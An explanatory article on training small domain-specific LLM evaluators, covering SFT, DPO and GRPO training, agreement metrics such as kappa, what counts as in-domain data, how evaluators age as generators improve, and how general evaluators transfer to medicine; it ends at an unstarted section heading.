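# Training data for domain-specific evaluator models

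## What an evaluator model is and how a small one is trained

An evaluator model, or LLM judge, is a large language model that grades the output of other language models. Researchers use evaluators to score benchmarks, compare versions of a system and supply the reward when training a new one. They use a model because fixed rules work poorly on free text, and experts in a field like medicine are slow and expensive. A script can mark a multiple-choice exam by matching letters, but two correct answers to an open question may share few words.

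In an invented example, a question asks which drug to give first in anaphylaxis, a sudden and life-threatening allergic reaction, and how to give it. The reference answer, which is known to be correct, is "adrenaline, injected into a muscle". One model answers "epinephrine in the outer thigh". An evaluator given the question, the reference and this response should output 1, for equivalent, because epinephrine is another name for adrenaline and the outer thigh muscle is the usual injection site. Another model answers "adrenaline, injected into a vein". The evaluator should output 0 for this response, even though it differs from the reference by only one word, because adrenaline in a vein can set off dangerous heart rhythms and doctors reserve it for patients under close monitoring.

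Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a small evaluator for this task on French medical questions. They also tested three simpler, standard measures of textual similarity, which correlated with a physician's verdicts at only 0.15 to 0.25, on a scale where 1 is perfect. In this field, the model whose responses the evaluator grades is called the generator, and the verdict that counts as correct, here the physician's, is called the gold label.

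### Kinds of judging

The verdicts on adrenaline are pointwise, meaning the evaluator scores each response on its own, with a 0 or 1 or on a longer scale. In pairwise judging, it receives two responses to the same question and picks the better one, though some designs allow a tie. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covers 49 healthcare studies, of which 42 relied mainly on pointwise scoring and 7 used pairwise comparison. It recommends pairwise judging for subjective qualities such as clarity of explanation, where relative judgements are steadier than absolute scores. However, pairwise judging requires more verdicts. Ten responses need ten pointwise verdicts but make 45 pairs, which need 90 verdicts if every pair is judged in both orders.

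Either kind can be reference-based or reference-free, depending on whether the evaluator is given a known correct answer. With a reference, the evaluator needs less knowledge of its own. The prompt in *MediQAl* (2025), a French medical question set, is an extreme case. It instructs the evaluator to give a score from 1 to 10 and to "never rely on your own medical knowledge". This works when the reference covers every acceptable answer, but references often don't. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) used open-ended versions of exam questions, for which the original answer may be only one of several correct ones, so its evaluator needed considerable medical knowledge.

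A list of criteria can take the place of a reference. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese clinical benchmark, attaches 30 yes-or-no criteria to each case, and the evaluator receives the clinical context, the response and one criterion at a time. Checking one criterion is a narrower task than judging whether the response is good medicine, but someone has to write the criteria.

### From questions to a trained evaluator

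Developers start from a general language model. They collect questions from the field, have one or more generators answer them, and attach a gold label to each response or pair. Belmadani and colleagues took 100 questions from a French website for medical students, generated one answer to each, and asked a clinician to score it 0 or 1. They then expanded the set to 184 examples by swapping answers between existing cases to create 42 more negatives and having OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase reference answers to create 42 more positives.

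Several training methods can use the same labelled cases, and *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares them. Here *x* is a case (the question and one or more responses) and *y* is the evaluator's output, a verdict with or without an explanation before it.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains the model to reproduce example outputs. Usually a stronger model, the teacher, writes several explanations and verdicts for each case. The developer keeps the outputs whose verdicts match the gold label, written *y*⁺. Because this filter checks only the verdict, it also keeps explanations that reach the right verdict by bad reasoning. Training then adjusts the small model's weights to make the kept outputs more probable, token by token. Developers can also leave out explanations, as Belmadani and colleagues did with an evaluator that outputs only a 0 or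 1.

**Direct preference optimisation (DPO)** also uses the outputs that SFT throws away. For each case it pairs a right output *y*⁺ with a wrong one, *y*⁻, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an output, π₀ is the probability that the model assigned to it before DPO, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right output gains probability relative to the wrong one. The constant β controls how close training keeps the model to its starting point. Singh and colleagues mostly used 0.1.

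**Reinforcement learning** needs no teacher. The model writes its own verdicts, and a rule rewards the ones that match the gold label. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for the same case and gives each one an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where *r* is the reward. Outputs with a positive advantage become more probable and the others less so. The model card for the French evaluator, *Phi-3.5-mini Medical Judge (SFT + GRPO)*, lists a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, plus 0.5 for correct format. Suppose the model samples four well-formed verdicts on one case and gets three right. The right ones then have an advantage of about +0.58 each and the wrong one −1.73. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the case contributes nothing. So a training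 set for GRPO needs cases that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, and a large pile of easy ones is worth little.

Developers often combine methods. Belmadani and colleagues ran five passes of SFT over their 184 examples and then two of GRPO. Any of the methods can update all of a model's weights or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains two much smaller matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix, adding their product to it. This reduces training memory, often enough to fit the job on a single graphics card.

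### JudgeLM, a general evaluator

The French evaluator is tiny by the standards of the field. In *JudgeLM*, an early and much larger example, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) distilled a general-purpose evaluator from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, by training smaller models on GPT-4's verdicts. They drew 105,000 questions from four public collections, gathered answers from 11 open models, picked two answers to each question at random and had GPT-4 score both and give reasons. They trained on 100,000 of these cases and held back 5,000 for testing. The labels cost about $4,000. Only 5.6% of the test questions were about health.

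One of their pairs shows how GPT-4's labels can improve on word-overlap metrics. The question says a band released two albums and asks how many it would have produced with two more. One answer is "4", and the other is a fragment that repeats the band's name and breaks off. Word-overlap metrics score the fragment higher because it shares words with the reference, but GPT-4 gives "4" ten points and the fragment one.

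Zhu and colleagues then looked for biases that remained after training. When they swapped the order of the two answers, their smallest model, with 7 billion parameters and 3,500 training cases, changed its verdict on 27% of pairs. Most of these changes favoured whichever answer came first. To reduce this bias, they added copies of training cases with the answers and their scores in reverse order. The share of stable verdicts rose from 73% to 79%, but agreement with GPT-4 rose only from 75.9% to 76.5%.

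A model trained and tested with reference answers agreed with GPT-4 on 80.2% of pairs, compared with 75.9% for one trained and tested without them. But when a model trained without references received them at test time, agreement fell to 73.1%, because its training had never included input in that form. Zhu and colleagues addressed this by dropping the reference from a random share of training cases. The resulting model reached 76.9% without references and 80.4% with them.

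More data helped throughout, with diminishing returns. The table shows the percentage agreement with GPT-4 for models of three sizes without any of these remedies.

| Training cases | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 33 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,500 | 75.9 | 80.6 | 85.4 |
| 10,000 | 78.9 | 83.2 | 87.5 |
| 30,000 | 81.4 | 84.4 | 88.8 |
| 100,000 | 83.7 | 85.9 | 90.1 |

Each threefold increase in training data improved the smallest model by two to three points. Model size mattered more, since the largest model trained on 3,500 cases beat the smallest trained on 100,000.

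The figures in the table measure how closely a student model copies its teacher, not how accurate it is or how often it agrees with people. On a separate test set with human labels, the 33-billion-parameter model matched the human verdict 75.2% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 65.1%. GPT-4 matched it 66.5% of the time. The two test sets have different mixes of questions, so the gap between 90% and 75% doesn't come only from differences between GPT-4's verdicts and people's.

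### Measuring agreement

Evaluator studies report several measures because a single percentage leaves out a lot. As a hypothetical example, a physician reads 200 responses and finds 40 wrong, and an evaluator grades the same 200.

| | Physician: wrong | Physician: right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator flags | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Evaluator passes | 10 | 140 | 150 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

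- Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the physician's: (30 + 140) / 200 = 85%.
- Sensitivity is the share of wrong responses that the evaluator flags: 30 / 40 = 75%.
- Specificity is the share of right responses that it passes: 140 / 160 = 87.5%.
- Precision is the share of flags that are deserved: 30 / 50 = 60%.
- Recall is the share of the class of interest that the evaluator finds. If that class is "wrong", recall equals sensitivity, 75%.
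- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, here 67%. It is high only if both are.

Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for luck. The evaluator flags 25% of responses and the physician 20%. If each did so at random, they would still agree on 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 65% of cases. Kappa compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with this chance level, *p*ₑ:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.65}{1-0.65}\approx 0.57$$

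A useless evaluator that passed everything would score 80% for accuracy on these responses, but its kappa and its sensitivity would both be 0.

Some of these metrics depend on the base rate, the share of responses that really are wrong, so they can change even when the evaluator doesn't. If the same evaluator grades 800 responses, of which again only 40 are wrong, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it flags 30 wrong responses and 95 right ones. Precision drops from 60% to 24% and kappa from 0.57 to 0.31, while accuracy rises slightly to 87%. A developer needs sensitivity and specificity to correct an error estimate for the evaluator's own mistakes.

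Precision and recall also depend on which class a study treats as positive. Belmadani and colleagues count "equivalent to the reference" as positive, so their recall is the share of *good* answers that an evaluator accepts. Before training, their small model had a recall of 98% and a precision of 36%. The published percentages imply that the physician accepted 150 of 500 answers, and that the model accepted 147 of those along with 262 of the 350 that the physician had rejected. The model therefore rejected only 25% of the bad answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 erred the other way, accepting only 48 of the 150 good answers, though its precision of 76% was the highest in the comparison. Its accuracy was 76.6%, compared with 70% for rejecting every answer.

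A pairwise evaluator's verdict is of little use if it depends on the order of the answers. Consistent accuracy, as Singh and colleagues define it, counts a pair as correct only if the evaluator picks the better response in both orders. Blind guessing scores 25%, and always choosing the first response scores 0. On pairs of answers to hard maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored only 31% before training. SFT on about 70,000 pairs raised this to 46%, DPO to 39% and the two together to 58%. A 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral started at 41% and reached 47% with SFT, 69% with DPO and 71% with both. The combination scored highest for all three models in the study, but whether SFT or DPO alone did better depended on the model. These results are for maths, with GPT-4o as teacher, and the methods could rank differently on clinical text.

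The MedJUDGE review found that kappa is the agreement measure healthcare studies report most often, though only 13 of its 49 studies reported it. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* found a kappa of 0.649 between medical experts and a large DeepSeek model. *GRASP* (2026), a study of medical questions about images, reports 0.87 for another DeepSeek model, which matched 168 of 179 physician labels. The second figure somewhat overstates the evaluator's agreement with physicians because it excludes the 21 of 200 answer pairs on which the two physicians disagreed, which are likely to be the hardest.

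### Why people train small evaluators, and how few are specialised

If large general models can reach such figures, a small evaluator needs some other justification. One is privacy, since a hospital that grades text about its patients may be unable to send it to an outside company but can run a model with a few billion parameters on its own machines. *ClinConsensus* includes an 8-billion-parameter evaluator trained on physicians' decisions, partly for this kind of local use. Another justification is cost. Zhu and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter model to grade 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight graphics cards. The model outputs scores first and can leave out the reasons.

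The third reason is that a downloaded model stays the same. Companies update commercial models without notice, so a score from March may be impossible to reproduce in June. The MedJUDGE review notes this problem and reports that none of the 49 studies it covered checked whether an evaluator's verdicts stayed consistent over time.

A small evaluator may perform well only on material like its training data, and its scores tend to drop on other material. *ClinConsensus* uses GPT-5.1 as its main grader rather than its own evaluator, in part because GPT-5.1 never trained on the benchmark's physician labels.

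Specialised evaluators remain rare. In the MedJUDGE review, 43 of 49 studies used evaluators without any medical specialisation. Of the other six, two specialised theirs only through the prompt, for instance by telling a general model to act as an expert, and four went beyond prompting. The review also lists supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in 11 studies, but that count appears to include work that fine-tuned the model under evaluation instead of the evaluator. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and found a similar pattern. OpenAI's models were the most common evaluators, and studies almost always adapted evaluators through prompt design.

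These evaluators also received little checking. Thirteen of the 49 studies in the MedJUDGE review used no human experts in validation, and the rest used a median of three. Thirty-six studies did not test for bias. In response, Li and colleagues propose the MedJUDGE framework, which sorts uses of evaluators into three tiers of clinical risk and sets stricter requirements for validity, safety and accountability at each higher tier. They acknowledge that its numerical thresholds are provisional. The most practical requirement for developers of small evaluators is that every fine-tuned evaluator undergo an independent test on clinical data held out from training, with bias and performance checked again after each retraining.

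## What "in-domain" means for an evaluator

A test on held-out clinical data is informative only if the data resemble the cases the evaluator will later grade, and "clinical" describes those cases only loosely. An evaluator's domain has at least four parts: the questions, the responses, the criterion it applies, and the setting (language, document type and institution). A case is in-domain if it resembles the training data in all four parts, so a marked difference in any one makes it out-of-domain.

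This is stricter than everyday usage, in which an evaluator trained on cardiology is in-domain for cardiology. Suppose its training data were English exam questions with answers from a 2024 model and labels for factual accuracy. Answers to the same questions from a 2026 model are out-of-domain for it. So are the original answers, if the developer now wants a verdict on their safety. The definition can't predict how much accuracy such a change costs, which takes an experiment. It does separate changes that call for different data:

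| What changes | What the developer has to collect |
|---|---|
| Questions | New questions, responses to them and gold labels |
| Responses, because of a new generator | New responses to the old questions, with gold labels |
| Criterion | New gold labels for the old responses |
| Setting | Usually all of these, from the new setting |

### The same answers under a different criterion

A patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin might ask what will relieve a headache, and a model might answer that ibuprofen relieves most headaches. An evaluator of factual accuracy should pass this answer because it is true, but an evaluator of safety should fail it because taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. The same input therefore has opposite gold labels under the two criteria. If an evaluator has learned the wrong criterion, relabeling its training text by the right one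 will help, but adding more text of the same kind won't.

Skill at one criterion may not carry over to another, even when the two sound alike. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) used language models to judge stories, both before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Every judge passed a basic competence check when asked which story was better, but only the two raw models passed when asked which was more creative. On scrambled text, some of the trained judges favoured one answer position. The trained models were general assistants, not fine-tuned evaluators, but small evaluators usually start from such assistants.

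In *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation across Modalities*, Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues (2026) had language models compare generated reports with reports by radiologists. One of their methods, GREEN, has the model list the errors in a report and then converts the list into a score. A second measure adds up the errors. The table shows how closely each measure's ranking of the reports matched the experts' ranking when GPT-4.1 mini was the evaluator. It uses Kendall's correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

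| What the experts provided | GREEN score | GREEN error count |
|---|---|---|
| Counts of errors | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| An overall score from 0 to 5 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

The measure that did better on one criterion did worse on the other, and the same reversal occurred with two other models. The change of criterion may not fully explain the reversal, because the reports with error counts were all for chest X-rays, while the others covered nine types of imaging.

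### Another kind of document, hospital or language

A chest X-ray report and a chest CT report can describe the same lungs in the same patient, but *CTest-Metric* (Sharma, Bejar and colleagues, 2026) explains why they differ for an evaluator. An X-ray is a flat image, and its report consists of short sentences about a limited stretch of anatomy. A CT scan is a volume made of many slices, and its report is denser, with a wider vocabulary, more anatomical detail, descriptions of lesions and measurements. An evaluator trained on X-ray reports hasn't been trained to check most of this, so CT reports are out-of-domain for it. However, at least one metric built on X-ray reports still agrees fairly well with experts' judgments of CT reports.

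The case also shows that the four parts overlap. Going from X-ray to CT changes the type of document, what there is to report, and which mistakes a generator can make. A developer who treats it as only a change of format, and collects just a few CT reports to teach the evaluator the layout, will miss the new kinds of error.

Radiologists' writing styles differ between hospitals, even for the same type of scan. Sharma and colleagues tested how sensitive metrics are to style by having Llama-3.1-8B rephrase generated CT reports while keeping the clinical content. Scores on F1-RadGraph, a common metric that extracts and compares findings from two reports, changed by −42% to +69%, depending on which model had written the reports. Nobody independently checked that the rephrasing preserved the meaning, so some of the score changes may reflect real changes in content. All the reports came from one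 public dataset, so the effect hasn't been tested at other institutions.

A change of language affects the evaluator's task even if the evaluator reads both languages equally well, because generators perform differently in each. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026), two physicians scored five models on the same clinical cases in English and French. On 64 general-practice cases, GPT-4-Turbo earned full marks 42% of the time in English and 27% in French, while Llama-3.1-405B did so 31% and 16% of the time. On 34 cases of infectious and tropical disease, however, OpenAI's o3 did better in French, earning full marks 68% of the time compared with 56% in English. Because the base rate of wrong answers can differ between languages, an evaluator's precision and kappa measured in English may not hold in French.

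### Questions and responses as two distributions

Singh and colleagues give a formal version of two of the four parts. For a pairwise evaluator, they write the distribution of inputs as

$$\mathcal{X}=\mathcal{Q}\times\mathcal{R}\times\mathcal{R}$$

where 𝒬 is the distribution of questions, with their subject and difficulty, and ℛ is the distribution of responses, with the abilities, style and quirks of the models that wrote them. ℛ appears twice because the evaluator reads two responses. The product is shorthand, since a response obviously depends on its question. The criterion and the setting are missing from the formula because the experiment holds them constant. Every prompt tells the evaluator to prefer correct reasoning and a correct final answer and to ignore style and length.

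Separating 𝒬 from ℛ lets us change one at a time. Singh and colleagues compare evaluators trained on responses from weak, mostly older generators with evaluators trained on responses from strong, mostly newer ones, and test both on each kind of response. These are the consistent accuracies for one base model, the 24-billion-parameter Mistral, trained with DPO on maths problems and tested on questions that were not in the training data.

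| | Tested on weak responses | Tested on strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak responses | 68.56 | 65.36 |
| Trained on strong responses | 66.30 | 69.73 |

Write Accₑ(Jₜ) for the accuracy of an evaluator trained on responses of type *t* and tested on responses of type *e*. Four of the five measures are differences between cells of this table:

- FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak) = 65.36 − 68.56 = −3.20. It is the change in accuracy when an evaluator trained on old responses meets new ones.
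- RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak) = 69.73 − 65.36 = +4.37. It is the gain on new responses from having trained on new responses.
- BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak) = 66.30 − 68.56 = −2.26. It is the cost, on old responses, of replacing the old evaluator with the new one.
- CompatibilityShift = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong) = 66.30 − 69.73 = −3.43. It compares the new evaluator's accuracy on old responses with its accuracy on the kind it trained on.

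The fifth measure, QuestionGen, keeps the type of response fixed and changes the questions. It is accuracy on unseen questions minus accuracy on new responses to questions from the training set. The Mistral evaluator trained on weak responses scored 68.56 on unseen questions and 76.57 on questions from the training set, so its QuestionGen is −8.01. The one trained on strong responses scored 69.73 and 79.12, so its QuestionGen is −9.39.

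### What happened when the generators improved

The full experiment used two question sets with known answers: DeepScaleR, with 40,000 olympiad-level maths problems, and MMLU-Pro, with 12,000 multiple-choice questions from 14 fields. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. On DeepScaleR they fell into two groups by pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is right. Four weak generators scored from 0.17 to 0.26, and five strong ones scored from 0.42 to 0.50. On MMLU-Pro, the same weak group scored from 0.34 to 0.43 and the strong group from 0.56 to 0.69.

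Singh and colleagues then paired a right response with a wrong one from the same generator. If they had mixed generators within a pair, an evaluator could have learned to recognise the better model's style. They used the same questions for the weak and strong sets, so a difference between the sets can't come from the questions. They never trained an evaluator on responses from its own base model. Each training set had about 70,000 pairs for DeepScaleR and 10,000 for MMLU-Pro.

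The table gives the DeepScaleR results, in percentage points, for three base models and three training recipes.

| Base model | Recipe | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| | DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| | SFT+DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B | SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
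| | DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| | SFT+DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B | SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| | DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| | SFT+DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

Every evaluator trained on weak responses did worse on strong ones, with an average loss of 3.6 points. The base models, before any evaluator training, also lost 2.7 to 4.7 points on the strong responses, or 3.5 on average. FutureProof therefore seems to measure mainly how much harder strong responses are to judge, and much less how outdated the training data are. The comparison is rough, because two of the three base models scored not far above random guessing.

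RefreshAdvantage doesn't have this problem, because it compares two evaluators on the same test pairs. It was positive in all nine cases and averaged about 4 points, with a maximum of 7.6. The gain from new responses was at most 2 points with SFT alone and at least 4 with recipes that included DPO. CompatibilityShift is also evidence that matching training responses to test responses helps, apart from any difference in difficulty. Untrained models scored higher on the weak responses, but eight of the nine evaluators trained on strong responses did worse on them.

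Whether the evaluator had seen the questions in training mattered at least as much. Accuracy was lower on unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the largest drop was 10.2 points, for Mistral-24B with SFT+DPO. Untrained models scored about the same on both sets of questions, so a difference in difficulty doesn't explain the gap. The evaluators had presumably learned answers to the training questions, which helped them grade new responses to those questions. SFT usually produced the smallest gap, but in most cases it also produced a less accurate evaluator.

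For a developer, the meaning of QuestionGen depends on how the evaluator will be used. An evaluator built for one fixed benchmark can legitimately benefit from training on that benchmark's questions. But if it will grade answers to new patients' questions, it can't train on those questions in advance, so a test that reuses training questions will overstate its accuracy.

On MMLU-Pro, Singh and colleagues trained only the two Mistral models, and the effects were smaller. FutureProof ranged from −0.1 to −1.8, RefreshAdvantage from +1.3 to +4.4, and QuestionGen from −1.1 to −4.5. Evaluators trained on strong responses judged weak responses about as well as evaluators trained on weak responses did, or slightly better. Singh and colleagues suggest that evaluators become outdated more slowly on knowledge questions than on reasoning questions. That would be useful for medicine, but the effects could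 also be smaller because the MMLU-Pro training sets were a seventh of the size. With 2,500 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, so the smallest of these differences could be chance.

Neither question set resembles clinical text. Each pair contained exactly one right answer, whereas two clinical responses can both be acceptable, or both dangerous in different ways. The researchers dropped any question that a generator got right all 20 times or wrong all 20 times, which left mostly questions of medium difficulty for that generator. Both responses in a pair came from the same generator, so the results don't cover the common task of comparing a new model with an old one.

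### Why better generators are harder to grade

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines the kinds of mistakes evaluators make. Fifteen models graded one another's answers to about 4,400 questions in maths, general knowledge and logical reasoning. They saw one answer at a time, without a reference answer. None had been specially trained as an evaluator, so the results reflect the difficulty of the task rather than stale training data.

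As generators improved, evaluators accepted right answers slightly more often but caught far fewer wrong ones. In maths, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak generators tend to make visible mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. Strong ones more often make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason from it consistently. A clinical equivalent would be a wrong diagnosis followed by a treatment plan that is correct for that diagnosis. A more capable evaluator helped little with answers from strong generators, where GPT-4o's advantage over a 7-billion-parameter model shrank because both missed most of the errors.

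Harder questions, by contrast, made evaluators reject more right answers, with no clear effect on how many wrong ones they caught. Evaluators often solved the problem themselves and compared results, and in the hard set 39% of their wrongful rejections contained a mistake in the evaluator's own solution. So the main risk is lower specificity on new questions and lower sensitivity on new generators, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

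The loss of sensitivity makes new generators look better than they are. Suppose an old generator gets 40% of its answers wrong and its successor gets 30% wrong. Ignoring any correct answers rejected by mistake, an evaluator with the two rejection rates above would flag 27% of the old generator's answers and 5% of the new one's, so a 10-point improvement would look like a 22-point improvement.

A generator's overall strength is only a rough guide to how hard its output is to grade. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested evaluators that judge how novel an idea is, and had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI take turns writing part of the test set. Ideas from GPT-5 reduced the evaluators' performance about as much as ideas from the newer GPT-5.4. An evaluator that looked reliable on ideas from one source could rank ideas from another backwards. Belmadani and colleagues also found that evaluators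 of French medical answers were sensitive to which model wrote the answers.

### How often to renew the training data

These results suggest renewing training responses when the generator changes, not on a fixed schedule. The weak generators in the Singh study date from June to October 2024 and the strong ones from September 2024 to March 2025, so after less than a year of progress an outdated evaluator scored about 4 points lower in maths and 3 lower on MMLU-Pro. But the dates overlap, and Qwen2.5-7B, one of the strong generators, came out a month before the weak Ministral-8B. A hospital may have to renew its responses after a month if it switches generators, but may have no reason to for two years if it keeps the same one.

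The first step after switching to a new generator is to have experts label a sample of its responses and check the evaluator against those labels. If the evaluator's accuracy is around 80%, it takes nearly 400 labelled responses to estimate it to within 4 points either way, which is about the size of the loss that the maths results suggest. Labels are free in maths because a program can compare final answers, but in medicine they may cost more than retraining the evaluator.

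If the evaluator needs retraining, Singh and colleagues' results favour starting again from the base model. They also tried continual training, which requires less training: DPO evaluators trained on weak responses made one further pass over strong ones. The table shows the change in accuracy on strong responses compared with the old evaluator.

| Base model | Continual training | Training from scratch |
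|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.3 | +7.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.0 | +4.3 |
| Mistral-24B | +0.7 | +4.4 |

Evaluators trained from scratch remain about 4 points more accurate than continually trained ones, which doesn't support Singh and colleagues' conclusion that continual training removes most of the advantage of starting from scratch. FutureProof improved for all three models, but for Ministral-8B it improved only because the model got worse at judging weak responses. Continual training ran for about 1,000 steps, compared with 2,800 for training from scratch, so a longer update might do better.

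One new evaluator can usually replace the old one, because training on strong responses lowered performance on weak ones by only about a point on average. A developer who grades old and new generators side by side could train on a mixture of their responses from the start, but the study didn't test that. It also didn't test evaluators with reference answers. Such evaluators may stay accurate longer, since a fluent wrong answer still differs from the reference.

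Labels can become outdated even if the generator stays the same, because people's standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. They kept only pairs in which neither model changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The same visitors became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share didn't change in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

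A pointwise label such as "acceptable" may therefore mean something different a year later, while a pairwise label is more durable. The voters were members of the public with no written criteria, so physicians who follow a rubric may drift less. Chen and colleagues removed most of the drift by using votes on other unchanged models as a baseline, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer of a clinical evaluator can do something similar by dating every label and having experts regrade a fixed set of old responses in each new round.

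## How evaluators trained outside a field perform inside it

Singh and colleagues' maths evaluators scored several points lower when only the questions or only the generator changed. Moving an evaluator from general conversation to medicine or law changes the questions, responses, criterion and setting all at once. Researchers have studied this move through three comparisons that are easy to confuse.

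| Comparison | What researchers test | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | One trained evaluator, on familiar and on unfamiliar material | Whether its accuracy holds up outside its training data |
| Specialist against generalist | A small evaluator trained for the field and a large general model, on the same cases | Which of the two to use |
| Matched data | Two copies of one model, trained on equal amounts of in-domain and general data, on the same cases | Whether in-domain data are worth more per example |

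Suppose a small evaluator scores 85% on general chat and 70% on cardiology answers, where a large general model scores 80%. Cardiology answers may be harder to grade, and the large model may be ahead because of its size. The scores therefore don't show that the small evaluator needs cardiology data. Only a matched-data study would show what those data add.

### Evaluators of general chat in 2024

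Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about transfer in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, where they ran four open evaluators on one another's test sets. JudgeLM was trained on GPT-4's verdicts, PandaLM on GPT-3.5's, Auto-J on human preferences, and Prometheus on questions, responses and scores that GPT-4 wrote. None of the four specialises in a profession, so the unfamiliar material was mostly general chat in another format or from other models.

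The table shows percentage agreement with each test set's labels, except in the last column, which shows correlation with the labelled scores. Bold marks an evaluator's own test set.

| Evaluator | JudgeLM test | PandaLM test | Auto-J test | Prometheus test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | **82.4** | 68.2 | 45.3 | 0.40 |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4 | **69.0** | 40.0 | 0.42 |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | **53.6** | 0.61 |
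| Prometheus-13B | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | **0.86** |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.74 |

The test sets differ in difficulty, so the table is best read down each column. On their own test sets, JudgeLM trailed GPT-4 by 2 points, Auto-J trailed it by 3 and PandaLM trailed it by 7, while Prometheus beat GPT-4. The gaps mostly widened on other test sets, and JudgeLM trailed GPT-4 by 12 points on Auto-J's. Auto-J held up better and outscored PandaLM on PandaLM's own test.

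Much of the loss came from a change of format. Prometheus learned to score one response at a time, and when Huang and colleagues had it pick the better of two, it got only 25% right on JudgeLM's test. The 54% in the table comes from having it score each response separately and then comparing the scores.

GPT-4 wrote the labels for the JudgeLM and Prometheus tests, so evaluators score higher on both by imitating GPT-4. The later version of GPT-4 in the table matched the JudgeLM test's labels only 84% of the time, which leaves JudgeLM, at 82%, almost no room to improve.

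Huang and colleagues also used tests that none of the four evaluators had trained for. The table gives percentage accuracy. Prometheus has 13 billion parameters in the first row and 7 billion in the others.

| Test | JudgeLM | PandaLM | Auto-J | Prometheus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with several turns | 48.7 | 55.2 | 51.7 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary pairs of answers | 62.0 | 59.0 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 93.5 |
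| Pairs whose wrong answer looks better (range over four sets) | 23–47 | 17–43 | 21–47 | 17–33 | 64–77 |
| Factual errors in answers to questions | – | – | 58.3 | 47.9 | 72.5 |
| Safety | 82.5 | 57.0 | 86.9 | – | 98.8 |

The third row matters most for medicine, where a wrong answer can be fluent and detailed. The trained evaluators scored below the 50% expected from guessing on these pairs, so they were systematically choosing style over correctness.

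Huang and colleagues argue that fine-tuning turns a language model into a classifier for a single task. As evidence, they trained DeBERTa, a much smaller model that classifies text but can't write it, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, almost as high as JudgeLM's own score. They also found that telling Auto-J to look for factual errors barely changed how accurately it found them.

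Other results fit this explanation less well. On Auto-J's test, DeBERTa scored 32%, compared with 48% for a language model trained on the same data. Auto-J's accuracy on the safety test fell from 87% to 72% without the instruction about safety, so it was still following some instructions. These tables also leave out the untrained base models, so some of the low scores may reflect how weak small models were in 2023.

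As a remedy, Huang and colleagues had the small evaluator judge every case, then sent its least confident verdicts to GPT-4. This matched GPT-4's accuracy for half the fees. The principle still applies, but the figures are out of date because several generations of newer models have followed both the small models and GPT-4.

### Translation metrics on biomedical text

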